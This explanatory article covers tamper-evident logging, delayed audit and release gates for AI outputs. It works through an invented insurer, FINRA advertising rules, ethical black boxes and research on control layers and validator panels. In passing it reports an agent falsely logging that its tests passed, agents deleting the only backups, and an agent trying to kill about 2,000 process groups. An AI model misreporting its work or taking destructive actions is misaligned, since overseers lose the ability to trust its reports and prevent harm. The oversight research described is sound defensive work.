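# Tamper-evident records and delayed audit of pre-approved AI outputs under a government regulator

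## How an autonomous system is recorded, audited and overseen

An autonomous system is software, or a machine controlled by software, that acts on its own decisions without waiting for a person to agree. Some of these systems release outputs that somebody approved in advance. A separate component logs each decision, an auditor reviews the log later, and the organisation in charge reports errors to a government regulator. Aviation has long used a similar arrangement, in which a recorder runs during the flight and investigators read the recording if something goes wrong. The alternative is to check each output before it takes effect, as a bank does when it requires a second employee to approve a large transfer.

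### Five roles and one insurance claim

In an invented example, an insurer's AI settles 10,000 small claims a day under an insurance regulator. The AI, called the deciding system, reads each claim and either pays or refuses it. The approver has ruled beforehand that claims below a set sum need no individual review, so the decision on such a claim is a pre-approved output. The recorder logs each decision with its inputs, its time and the version of the AI that made it, and the AI cannot edit these records. The auditor carries out a delayed audit, reviewing all or a sample of the decisions after they have taken effect. The regulator, a government body, permits the system to run, receives reports of errors, and can investigate or stop the system.

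The insurer is the operator, the organisation that runs the system and answers for it to the regulator. An operator can easily set the ceiling, own the recorder and employ the auditor all at once, in which case the people with the most to lose from bad news are also the ones who handle it. Security engineers have an old rule against this, called separation of duties. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the US standards body NIST lists this rule among its security controls, along with the protection of audit records from unauthorised change and deletion.

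Suppose a customer files an insurance claim for a cracked phone. The AI reads the photograph and the policy and settles on 240 dollars, and software confirms that this is below the ceiling. The payment goes out two seconds after the claim arrives, and the recorder writes its entry at the same moment. Nine days later, an auditor reviews the claim as part of a sample and finds that the policy had lapsed a week before the phone broke. The AI had misread the expiry date. The insurer fixes the fault, looks for other claims with the same mistake, and works out whether it must tell the regulator. That usually depends on whether the error is a serious incident, meaning one grave enough that the law requires a report to a public authority. The threshold differs from law to law. One wrong payment of 240 dollars is very unlikely to qualify, but a fault that refused thousands of valid claims might, and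 the regulator could then demand the records or order the insurer to stop.

The two seconds are the latency, the time between a request and its output taking effect. The exposure window is the time between an error taking effect and somebody finding and stopping it, which here is nine days plus the repair time. Software faults usually recur, and if this one affects one claim in a thousand, the insurer makes ten wrong payments a day and about ninety before the auditor notices. A check before release would have increased the latency of every claim, including the 9,990 a day that the fault did not affect. If the check had caught the misread date, there would have been no exposure window.

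An auditor's findings depend on what the recorder wrote down. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) specifies that each entry should show who acted, under what authority, on what, under which policy and with what outcome. For the phone claim, the entry would show the version of the AI, the standing approval for small claims, the customer's policy, the rule on the ceiling and the 240 dollars paid. The compliance guides reviewed in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* recommend that the recorder write each entry when the event happens, since an account pieced together at the end of a job depends on whatever information survives.

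Keeping the recorder separate from the deciding system helps expose unsupported claims in the system's own record. *Hearsay* (2026) illustrates this with AI agents, language models that use tools and act on other systems. A second program, outside the agent's own software, keeps a ledger of that software's traffic with the model and its actions on its surroundings, two points the software cannot avoid. In one run, the agent's own record ended by reporting that its code had passed its tests. The outside ledger had no matching event, so the comparison flagged the sentence.

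### What somebody can approve in advance

Advance approval can cover an exact output, a class of outputs, or the system that produces them. Each kind of approval leaves something different unchecked when an output is released.

An insurer might approve the exact wording of forty standard letters for an AI to send. When the AI sends one, a person has already read every sentence in it, but nobody has checked whether it is the right letter for that customer. Even a well-drafted refusal does harm if it goes to someone with valid cover.

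The phone claim belongs to a class of outputs within set limits. The approver chose the kind of claim and the ceiling but never saw the payment. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which collects design practices from 274 academic and industry sources, describes the software counterpart, a built-in guard that lets an AI component run only under predefined conditions. Such a guard checks very little before release. It compares a sum with a ceiling, so an incorrect payment of 240 dollars passes as easily as a correct one. Limits on single outputs also don't limit the total. Ten thousand payments, each below the ceiling, can add up to a serious loss, and a customer who learns the ceiling can split one large claim into three small ones.

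Approval of the whole system is the broadest kind. Lu and colleagues call it a "building code", under which an authority assesses AI systems against mandatory rules and no system may go on sale until the authority approves it. The authority then has evidence of how the system did on test cases but none about any particular output, and live claims may differ from the test cases. The system now running may also not be the one that passed. As Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, an operator could swap the model or switch off a safety filter and still produce well-formed, properly signed records.

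Several of these approvals can apply to the same payment. The regulator may license the insurer's AI, the insurer may then allow it to settle small claims, and each payment may go out with an approved standard letter. None of the three approvals covers whether a particular customer was owed the money, so the auditor has to check that afterwards.

### Fingerprints, signatures and seals

Audit and oversight depend on the log. *NovaFabric* (2026), the design document for a "black-box recorder" of AI agents, states, "A log anyone can edit is not evidence." Without cryptographic protection, a doctored record looks exactly like a genuine one.

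The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same characters. Changing $240 to $2,400 in a claim produces an entirely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches the first one's fingerprint. But a hash reveals tampering only to a reader who got the original fingerprint from somewhere the forger could not reach. An employee with access to both a claim and its stored hash could rewrite them without leaving a trace. To prevent this, record keepers chain the hashes of successive entries together and give summaries to outsiders.

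A digital signature ties a record to a particular key. The signer uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a signature from the record. Anyone can test the signature with the matching public key, and the test fails if even one character of the record has changed. The signature identifies only the key. According to Sokolov, it proves that the record came from a key held by the software running the agent, but not what that software was.

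*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) combines these tools in a scheme for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. One hash lets an outsider check that nobody altered the assessment after the AI produced it. Another shows that the file assessed is the file the applicant submitted. A signature ties the result to approved hardware and software, and a timestamp from a trusted authority shows that the assessment came before any dispute about it. An insurer could give the same proofs to a customer who contests a refusal. They would show that the refusal had not been altered, but the customer would still have to argue that it was wrong.

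A log with such protections is tamper-evident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* gives the usual definition, which is that a later change, a deletion or a gap in the record is detectable. A paper seal over a jar lid works on the same principle, because anyone can still open the jar but the buyer can see that it has been opened. Writers on logging often use "tamper-evident" and "tamper-proof" interchangeably, but "tamper-proof" would mean that no change is possible. That rarely holds for data on a computer, since whoever controls the disk can usually wipe it. If someone at the insurer deleted the entry for the phone claim, a tamper-evident log would not bring it back, but the auditor would see that an entry was missing and could ask why.

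### From flight recorders to the ethical black box

Flight data recorders came into use on larger aircraft in 1958, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Early models stored the time, navigation data and control movements, while modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters. Cockpit voice recorders could at first store only the last thirty minutes of sound, and in many investigations the important part came earlier.

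Investigators trust these devices only partly because of what they contain. Sokolov emphasizes custody: parties other than the airline build and seal the recorder and control its opening. An AI operator's own log is more like a logbook written by the crew. Even if the log is honest and tamper-evident, its credibility still depends on the operator.

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without that transparency. Winfield (2017), in a blog post with the same title, said that all robots should have one as standard. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi,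 Dennis and colleagues, 2017), which Winfield co-wrote, argued that officials who certify a robot need to read its ethical rules before it goes into use, and that accident investigators need the black box's record of the sequence of its internal states afterwards. The paper thus combined advance approval with a record for later investigation, although the standards for certifiers to apply did not yet exist.

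The 2022 draft standard turned the proposal for an ethical black box into a data format. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect what the robot does. By default, the box stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera images perhaps every ten. Each decision can be logged as a four-digit code with room for a reason, such as "obstacle detected", but this field is optional, so a box could meet the draft standard without logging any decisions. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield himself called the draft incomplete because it covered only the data and their format.

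Two of the draft's design choices suit a crash investigation better than a delayed audit. When its storage is full, the box overwrites its oldest records. A box with room for 50,000 entries would have overwritten the insurer's phone claim on the Saturday, four days before the auditor reached it. Each record also ends in a checksum that the draft describes as non-cryptographic. The checksum catches accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately alters a record can compute a matching checksum, so the box is not tamper-evident.

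A later trial gives some idea of how useful such a box is to an investigator. In February 2024, volunteers in Bristol acted out a workplace accident with a powered exoskeleton, and two other volunteers who did not know the script investigated it. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that the investigators established a loss of power with high confidence, because every value in the log fell to zero when the wearer fell. They could not determine whether the wearer had earlier pushed a colleague. The log showed no arm movement at the time, but it lacked the muscle-sensor readings because of an unplanned fault. The trial was a single staged case, and the investigators had only a day, while real investigators would have weeks.

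Developers of recorders for software agents have since borrowed aviation terms and added cryptography. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents that work through long tasks, though its trials used mostly synthetic workloads and only five real runs of a coding agent. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* sets out common requirements for logging events in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the standard had reached its final draft by June 2026 but was not yet final.

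The analogy with aircraft has an important limit. A crash is obvious without an audit, but a wrong payment of 240 dollars can go unnoticed in an intact log for years unless someone looks for it.

### Two places to put the check

Lu and colleagues list the options for a decision made by AI. The system can carry it out automatically, an expert can approve or override it first, or a fallback can return the system to its earlier state afterwards. Supporters of delayed audit prefer to release pre-approved outputs at once and put their effort into the record, later review and repair. Supporters of a release gate, a check that an output must pass before it takes effect, answer that review is most useful while it can still prevent harm. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how far anyone can trust the record, how long a check takes, how many errors a late audit finds, and how soon the regulator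 hears of them.

The insurer already combines review before payment with later audit. A human adjuster reviews claims above a set sum, and the system pays smaller claims in two seconds. Those who favor later audit would raise that sum and move adjusters into the audit team, while those who favor prior review would lower it or have every claim checked before payment.

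## The case for releasing pre-approved outputs at once and auditing them later

Supporters of delayed audit start from the fact that skilled reviewers have limited time. If they must check every output, they spend most of that time on outputs with nothing wrong.

This debate took place publicly in US finance in 2026. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that supervises US broker-dealers, requires a registered principal (a qualified supervisor) to approve most public advertising before a firm uses it. In July, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposed letting each firm decide, according to risk, which pieces need advance approval. It cited the speed and volume of AI-generated material as one reason.

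In *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*, model-risk practitioner Gupta (2026) wrote in support, "When a generative model drafts ten thousand, reviewing any one of them is theater." Gupta wants firms to supervise the model instead of reviewing every message. A firm would test the model against the advertising rules before using it and then watch its live output for the same faults. People would read the risky material, such as performance claims, and sample the rest.

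### Volume

A firm can use software to multiply its outputs overnight, but it needs time to hire and train reviewers. Collins, another commenter, compared the amount of content that sales staff and outside parties can now create with the number of people in advertising compliance. The International Council for Derivative Trading, or ICFDT (2026), argued that the approval rule dates from a time when a firm produced "a countable number of discrete pieces". Applying the rule to everything gives a routine market commentary the same attention as a sales pitch for a complex product. The council disclosed that it sells professional credentials that might become more important under the new rule.

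Based on FINRA's data, the pressure seems uneven across firms. Between 2023 and 2025, 593 firms filed advertising with FINRA. They filed an average of 299 pieces each, but the median firm filed eight. These figures understate how much material firms produce, because some of it doesn't have to be filed.

*GaleStorm™*, by Young, Teske and Thornton, proposes a system in which AI audits other AI. It says that US health insurers handle 14 billion claims a year and that reviewing 1% of them, at two minutes each, would require over 12,000 full-time auditors. Those inputs actually give about 2,250 auditors, since 140 million claims would take about 4.67 million hours to review and a full-time auditor works 2,080 hours a year. Reaching 12,000 would require spending nearly 11 minutes on each claim or reviewing 5.3% of all claims. Young founded a company that has applied for patents on parts of the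 design.

Reviewing every claim for two minutes would take about 224,000 auditors. At 100,000 dollars a year each, they would cost about 22 billion dollars, roughly half a percent of the 4 trillion the paper gives for US healthcare and well below its estimate of 60 to 100 billion lost to fraud. Full human review would therefore be very expensive but possible, and whether it saved money would depend on how much fraud it caught. The two minutes are also an assumption, since a routine claim might take seconds and a disputed operation an hour.

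The argument from volume holds only if the reviewer is a person. Software can check outputs about as fast as other software produces them, and Young and colleagues themselves hope that later designs will block violations before they take effect. Volume also limits delayed audit. People who cannot read everything before release cannot read everything afterwards either, so they have to sample and will miss some problems, as a later section explains. But a delayed auditor can choose what to read and spend an hour on one doubtful claim without delaying the other 9,999.

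### Delay

A release gate delays every output to stop the faulty ones. Firms must send FINRA any fund advertising that contains performance rankings the fund company devised itself at least ten business days before using it, then wait for clearance. In 2025 the average wait was 17 business days. FINRA found fault with 176 of the 1,315 such filings between 2023 and 2025, so the rule also delayed 1,139 sound advertisements. FINRA now proposes that firms publish this material at once and file it within ten business days. Delay can do more harm in medicine, where Utah's prescription pilot, covered later, moves review from before release to after it.

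The argument for immediate release assumes that waiting harms someone. A performance ranking may be out of date after three weeks, but a customer with a cracked phone would hardly notice if the insurer paid in two hours instead of two seconds. The argument is therefore strongest where checks before release are slow, and an operator can sometimes speed those checks up instead. FINRA's average review of material filed before use took 40 business days in 2023, and by 2025 FINRA had cut that time by more than half while still reviewing the material before use.

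### Reversibility

If the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, it can pay later with interest. Young and colleagues' design also includes a way to correct mistakes. After the software reaches a verdict on a medical claim, the doctor has 15 to 60 minutes to dispute it. In their example, a surgeon challenges the findings on a $14,200 knee operation and gets one of them overturned before the verdict becomes final.

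An error can be repaired only if somebody notices it and the correction makes the victim whole. Complaints tend to reveal underpayments, but the insurer can't rely on them to find overpayments, because customers who get too much usually keep quiet. Some corrections also come too late, since withdrawing an advertisement does not undo the purchase it prompted. FINRA concedes that under its proposal investors may be more likely to act on false or misleading information before anyone corrects it. It nevertheless rates the risk as low because its reviews are now fairly quick, most filings comply, and firms would still face enforcement and the cost of putting things right.

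A rough formula connects delay with reversibility. Let D be the cost of checking and delaying one output, p the share of outputs with an error, and H the harm that an uncorrected error does. Let g be the share of that harm that a gate would prevent, and a the share that a later audit would prevent or repair. Leaving aside the cost of the audit itself, immediate release is better when

D > p × H × (g − a).

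Suppose the insurer makes one error per thousand claims, each error costs 240 dollars, and a gate would prevent 90% of the harm while a later audit would prevent 50%. The right-hand side is then about ten cents per claim. Two minutes of an adjuster's time cost more than that, so the insurer should pay first and audit later. For claims of 200,000 dollars with the same error rate, the figure is 80 dollars, which justifies a check of several minutes. If an error can kill someone, that harm cannot be repaired later, and any number for H is hard to defend.

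### Learning

Some faults cannot be detected from a single output. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, mention complaints that the algorithm behind the Apple Card gave men higher credit limits than women, which led regulators to investigate. A reviewer who approved one applicant's limit could not have confirmed or ruled out such a difference without a record of many other decisions to compare. Cobbe and colleagues argue for records of the whole process, from the commissioning of a system to the effects of its decisions, because problems often start outside the model, for instance with a bad assumption about where to use it.

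FINRA's proposal is an example of learning from reviewed cases. Its staff found fault with 69% of the advertisements firms filed in their first year of membership, but only 13% of the fund rankings. FINRA therefore wants to keep advance filing for new firms, with the one-year period starting at their first filing, but let firms publish fund rankings before review.

Both of those figures, however, come from material that firms filed before using it. The argument from learning therefore doesn't require a late review, because a review before release can teach the same lesson if it leaves a usable record and somebody studies it. But a late review can also consider the consequences. By the time an auditor reads the phone claim, the customer may have complained or sent the money back, which nobody could have known before payment.

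### "Auditable Agents" and the objection from blocking

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, make the most developed case for building AI agents so that somebody can audit them afterwards. They describe an agent that reads customer records and sends an email, and a recipient who reports the next day that the email disclosed something it should not have. An investigator then needs to establish what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. The paper lists five properties that an agent system needs before anyone can answer with confidence:

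- **Action recoverability:** the record contains each relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry that notes a database query but omits its terms fails this test.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** the record includes the retries, approvals and handovers around an action. The email might have been a second attempt after a policy check blocked the first.
- **Policy checkability:** an auditor can decide from the record whether the action complied with a given rule.
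- **Responsibility attribution:** an auditor can trace the action back through every agent, tool and person involved.
- **Evidence integrity:** the record is tamper-evident. The paper's scale runs from no protection to signed entries that outsiders can verify.

A simple proof about the third property shows that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the auditor cannot decide whether the system complied, however long the log is. An insurer that forbids payments on lapsed policies but never records expiry dates could keep a flawless log of ten million payments and still be unable to audit that rule.

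Nian and colleagues also answer the objection that blocking bad actions matters more than auditing them. They agree that blocking matters a great deal, but reply that "an allowed action still needs a trace" and that a blocked one still needs an explanation. Their evidence comes from Aegis, a tool that inspects each action before it runs. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless actions. It also wrote signed, hash-chained records and added only milliseconds of delay.

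This reply justifies using audits alongside a release gate such as Aegis, but not removing the gate. The paper also acknowledges limits to its evidence. The researchers built all the tools they tested, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. Their method covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval", so it cannot cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

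### How US broker-dealers divide the two kinds of review

FINRA's existing rules already combine advance approval with later review. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts written communications into classes, and FINRA's *3110. Supervision* governs how firms review those that may go out unapproved. The main classes are these:

| Communication | Review inside the firm | Filing with FINRA |
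|---|---|---|
| Message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | May follow use | None |
| Message to institutional investors only | May follow use | None |
| Post in an interactive online forum | May follow use | None |
| Material that neither recommends nor promotes anything | May follow use | None |
| Fund advertising to more than 25 retail investors | Before use | Within 10 business days after first use |
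| Fund advertising with the fund company's own rankings | Before use | At least 10 business days before use |
| Advertising in public media by a firm in its first year | Before use | At least 10 business days before use |

The timing of review depends mainly on how many people will see a message, how expert they are and whether it tries to sell them something. FINRA can also order a firm that has broken the standards to file its material in advance. The rules include exceptions for pre-approved outputs. A firm may reuse another firm's advertisement without fresh approval if FINRA has reviewed it favorably and nobody has materially changed it. A firm need not refile a template after updating its figures.

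A firm that sends correspondence without reviewing it first must train its staff, document the training and check that they follow the procedures. The record of each later review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on a significant problem. Under the supervision rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." Supervisors may not review their own work or report to the people they supervise, although very small firms can document an exception.

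FINRA's reviewers found faults, some of them only technical, in 10% of the 172,898 advertisements that firms filed after first use between 2023 and 2025. Under the rules, a principal should already have approved each of these, including the roughly 17,000 with faults. Later review therefore finds errors that prior approval misses, but nobody knows how many more there would have been without that approval. Later review is also slow. A firm has ten business days to file, and FINRA's review took another 15 on average in 2025, so a misleading advertisement could run for five weeks before FINRA objected.

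The threshold of 25 readers fits AI badly. A chatbot can write a different message to each of 10,000 customers and repeat the same mistake in all of them. Each message has one reader, so it can apparently count as correspondence, whereas an advertisement with that mistake would have needed a principal's approval.

### Conditions for relying on a later audit

The case for delayed audit depends on a trustworthy record. Arroyave, who supports FINRA's proposal, warned that firms must capture a communication before anyone can review it. Missing records are hard to replace. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signature in each agent's text, so that an auditor can tell later which agent wrote what. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, the method identified the right agent only 21 to 25% of the time.

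The audit also has to find errors soon enough. The insurer's misread expiry dates cost it 2,400 dollars a day, so it would lose about 22,000 dollars if an auditor noticed after nine days. After a year the loss would be 876,000 dollars, and many of the customers would have spent the money.

Finally, someone must be obliged to act on the auditor's findings. Cobbe and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, describe accountability as a relationship between an actor who gives an account and a forum that can impose consequences. An audit team that can only send memos to the managers who set the payment ceiling is a weak forum. It is much stronger if it can suspend automatic payments itself, or if the managers must pass its findings to the regulator.

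## The case for checking each consequential output before release

Even an auditor with the power to suspend payments acts only after some outputs have taken effect. Supporters of checking outputs before release think that is too late for consequential ones, meaning those that could do serious or lasting harm.

### Harm that nobody can undo

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical case of an AI agent that keeps a company's database disks below 80% full. The disk that stores backups reaches 95%, and the agent finds a folder on it named "active". It assumes the folder holds unfinished backups and deletes them. They were actually the only copies from which the company could restore its live database. The command is well formed, the agent has permission to run it, and the log records it accurately, but the backups are already gone when an engineer reads the entry.

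A later audit would prevent or repair almost none of the harm here, so that share in the previous section's formula is close to zero. The company can still use the log to avoid a second deletion or settle who should pay for the first. Medicine has many irreversible cases, and Utah's Medical Licensing Board has objected to the state's prescription pilot.

Consequential outputs may be a small part of the total. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's AI model, Claude, to classify about a million actions by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). Checking only those actions before release would leave more than 99% unaffected. But nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where many changes are easy to undo. Claude also judged each action in isolation, so it could have missed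 harm that builds up over several steps.

### The odd case inside an approved class

Someone who approves a class of outputs has a typical output in mind. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a person asked to approve the command "python3 setup.py". Approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, even though the command looks like a routine installation.

Tests suggest that fixed limits can miss many unsafe actions. He and Yu wrote rules for changes to cloud computing systems, such as a ban on deleting a storage volume that had no backup label. The rules let through 34.7% of the unsafe changes, because many of the dangers depended on circumstances not shown in the request.

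The insurer's ceiling failed to catch the lapsed policy behind the phone claim in the same way. Supporters of delayed audit can reply that the insurer should add the expiry date to its limits. It should, but software that independently looks up the date before each payment is a release gate.

### One fault, thousands of outputs

An adjuster who misreads policies can mishandle a few dozen claims a day. Suppose an update makes the insurer's AI misread the expiry date on one claim in ten and refuse to pay. It would wrongly refuse 1,000 customers a day, or 9,000 before an auditor noticed on the ninth day. A gate that caught 90% of these errors would let 100 through on the first day, but it would hold back the other 900, and someone would probably ask why within hours. The gate would therefore shorten the exposure window even for the errors it missed.

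Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss inside the company. During a long session, its coding agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated gate flagged the commands before they ran, whereas an audit the next morning would have been too late to prevent the damage.

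An operator can get part of this benefit without a gate. An alarm on the refusal rate would also have gone off on the first day, though only after some customers had received their letters.

### Audits that are easy to cut

If the insurer employs too few people at a release gate, claims pile up and customers complain, but with too few auditors, payments still go out on time and the number of known errors falls. An operator that needs to save money therefore has a reason to cut the audit team first.

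The evidence that operators do this is indirect. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from defence to banking about AI in software. Those at software-services firms consistently reported that people have to check AI output and that this work is growing faster than they can keep up with. In one national government's digital service, about 94% of development staff used AI tools daily while managers were still writing the policies. Bosch and colleagues conclude that trust based on later results works poorly when feedback comes late or a single bad output could be catastrophic.

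However, they did not compare spending on early and late review. People under pressure also skip early checks. One interviewee described engineers who gave an underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop.

### A panel of separate models

He and Yu designed Semantic Quorum Assurance for agents that manage cloud systems. The agent cannot change anything itself. Instead, it submits a proposal that lists the target, the exact operations and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, such as having a working backup. It attaches a signed record of the data it read and the tools it used.

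A control program then scores the possible consequences from 0 to 1. Leaving out some adjustable weights, the basic score is

R = max(B × P, I, S),

where B is the share of the system affected, P the level of privilege required, I the irreversibility of the change and S the sensitivity of the data. Because the formula takes the largest term and not the average, a permanent deletion scores high even if it touches only one folder. Stale or missing evidence raises the score further.

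AI models called validators judge the proposal and vote on it. The score determines how many vote, which was two, four or seven in the tests. The validators come from different model families and play different roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist. Each reads the proposal in a sealed environment, cannot change the system, and signs its vote. The proposal passes if the approving votes, weighted by reliability and confidence, reach a threshold that rises with the score. A validator in a critical role can veto the proposal alone if its confidence is high enough.

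Finally, the gate checks the signatures and recomputes which validators should have voted, so nobody can substitute a panel more likely to approve. If any step fails, the system stays unchanged, the gate logs the refusal, and the agent receives an error message.

When a single model checked its own proposals, it approved 18.5% of the unsafe ones. The mixed panel approved 0.3%, about two in 600 trials, and wrongly refused 3.1% of the safe ones. He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates and did the labelling themselves, so a live system might well be harder to check.

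Critics of automated gates object that a checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks, and these tests support the objection. When all the validators came from one model family, the panel approved 21.0% of the unsafe changes, no better than the single model alone. The mixed panel's rate rose to 8.4% in a simulation where its members' failures were fully correlated. A telecoms architect told Bosch and colleagues that developers should build an AI and its guardrails separately, for the same reason that programmers should not write the only tests of their own code. Separate development helps, but models from different companies may still have learned the same mistakes from the same text.

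### A control layer that holds the keys

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) uses written rules and live data where the other design uses a panel. The AI sees a disguised map of the system, in which "Node-A7x" might stand for a real server. It can only propose an action and give a reason. For example, it might propose shutting down Node-A7x because its processor is overloaded. A control layer checks the proposal against the operator's policy and the true state of the system, then the reason against current readings. If the processor is at 15% of capacity, the control layer rejects the proposal.

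A proposal that passes both checks receives credentials that cover only the proposed action and expire when it ends. If the control layer cannot read a proposal or complete a check, it refuses the proposal by default, and the denial goes into a hash-chained log.

In a test with 10,000 simulated proposals, the rules stopped 2,325 of the 2,500 unsafe ones, and the check on reasons stopped the other 175. A perfect score on simulated cases is weak evidence about cases nobody thought to simulate. For example, the agent that deleted the backups could have given a true reason, since the disk was nearly full. To stop the deletion, the control layer would have needed a rule protecting the backup folder.

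### A checkpoint that issues receipts

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may issue refunds up to a set sum. That permission does not establish whether a particular refund needs a manager's consent or whether the company has suspended refunds at the time. Their design, AgentBound, therefore consults three authorities before each action. The agent's delegation sets out what it may do and spend. The owner's signed rules specify, among other things, when to ask a person. A contract from the website or service that will carry out the action describes the action's effects and whether they are reversible.

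Each authority returns a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest one applies. If the delegation permits a refund but the owner's rules require review, the refund is held until a person reviews it. If the delegation forbids the refund, no later approval can release it.

AgentBound then produces a receipt, which the agent signs and the checkpoint countersigns. The receipt identifies the version of every rule applied, so an outsider can later rerun the decision and check whether the verdict followed from the rules. Kaul and colleagues have published a plan for testing AgentBound but no results.

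All three designs record what they allow and what they block, as Nian and colleagues recommend. Semantic Quorum Assurance depends on later review, because He and Yu want to adjust the validators' weights by comparing past votes with the outcomes. They also want someone to audit every emergency override.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

The automated gates take between milliseconds and a few seconds, as a later section explains. Human reviewers take longer, and they get tired. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 reviewers. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The study could not rule out that the code had improved. A general rise in leniency is a less likely explanation, because approval of human-written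 code in the same projects fell over the same period.

In a more direct test of reviewers, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or refuse commands from its coding agent, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automated gate blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic sells the product that contains this gate, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests to run single commands but reject 39% of the plans it shows them, so they seem to review more carefully when a question is worth their time.

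*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, also found that people clicked through familiar prompts from habit or under time pressure. It suggests that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can stop paying attention long before a failure reveals it.

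*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how reviewer fatigue affects the design of a review gate. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 checks and then becomes steadily less reliable. When a filter sent this reviewer all 125 actions, most of them difficult, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer was less tired. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and did not measure it in people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the model shows how additional review can make a system less safe.

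Fatigue is a good argument against having people check every output, but a much weaker one against having them check only the few serious ones before release. Auditors who review outputs after release also spend most of their day reading correct decisions, so they presumably tire too, although no customer is waiting for them to finish.

### Sorting outputs by reversibility and harm

Both sides can accept a rule that sorts outputs by whether the operator could reverse an error and how much harm the error would do in the meantime. An output can wait for an audit if any error would be small or easy to reverse, but the risk of a large, irreversible error justifies a check before release, by a person if the stakes are high enough. Anthropic applies a version of this rule through an automated gate meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment,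 and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The insurer might sort its outputs like this:

| Output | Consequence of an error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of 240 dollars | Small loss, perhaps permanent | Release at once and audit a sample |
| Refusal of a 240-dollar claim | The insurer can pay later with interest | Release at once, then audit a sample and every complaint |
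| Payment of 200,000 dollars | Large loss that may be hard to recover | An adjuster approves it first |
| Letter with medical details | Nobody can make the wrong recipient forget it | Software confirms the recipient first |
| Cancellation of a policy | The customer's house may burn down without cover | Software checks the grounds, then an adjuster approves |
| New payment rule for all claims | A small error repeats thousands of times | Staff test and approve the rule first |

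The first row shows why the rule needs both questions. The insurer may never recover a 240-dollar overpayment, but it can afford the loss. Because repeated overpayments could add up to more than it can afford, it should also pause automatic payments if the daily total or the refusal rate moves far outside its usual range.

If 0.8% of the insurer's 10,000 daily outputs were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, the gate would hold 80 a day. Two adjusters could split these and spend ten minutes on each. The insurer's real share might be very different, and people will disagree about which outputs to hold. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe.

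The insurer also has a motive to call outputs reversible, since it saves money on every output that skips the check before release. The regulator could therefore set the classes when it licenses the AI and require the recorder to log each output's class. An auditor who found a cancelled policy logged with the small payments would then know that it had been misclassified.

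## How a recorder makes tampering visible

If the insurer logs a cancelled policy among the small payments, an auditor can catch it only if nobody has changed the entry since. The insurer may well want to change it, and usually can because it owns the machine. Methods for exposing such changes come in layers, and a log with only the simplest can look secure even though the insurer's own staff could rewrite it.

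### An append-only file

The simplest protection is a file that allows new entries at the end but no changes to old ones. Most operating systems offer this as a setting. It stops the AI from editing its own history and a colleague from changing old entries by accident. But an administrator can switch the setting off, change the phone claim and switch the setting back on, and the file will look untouched.

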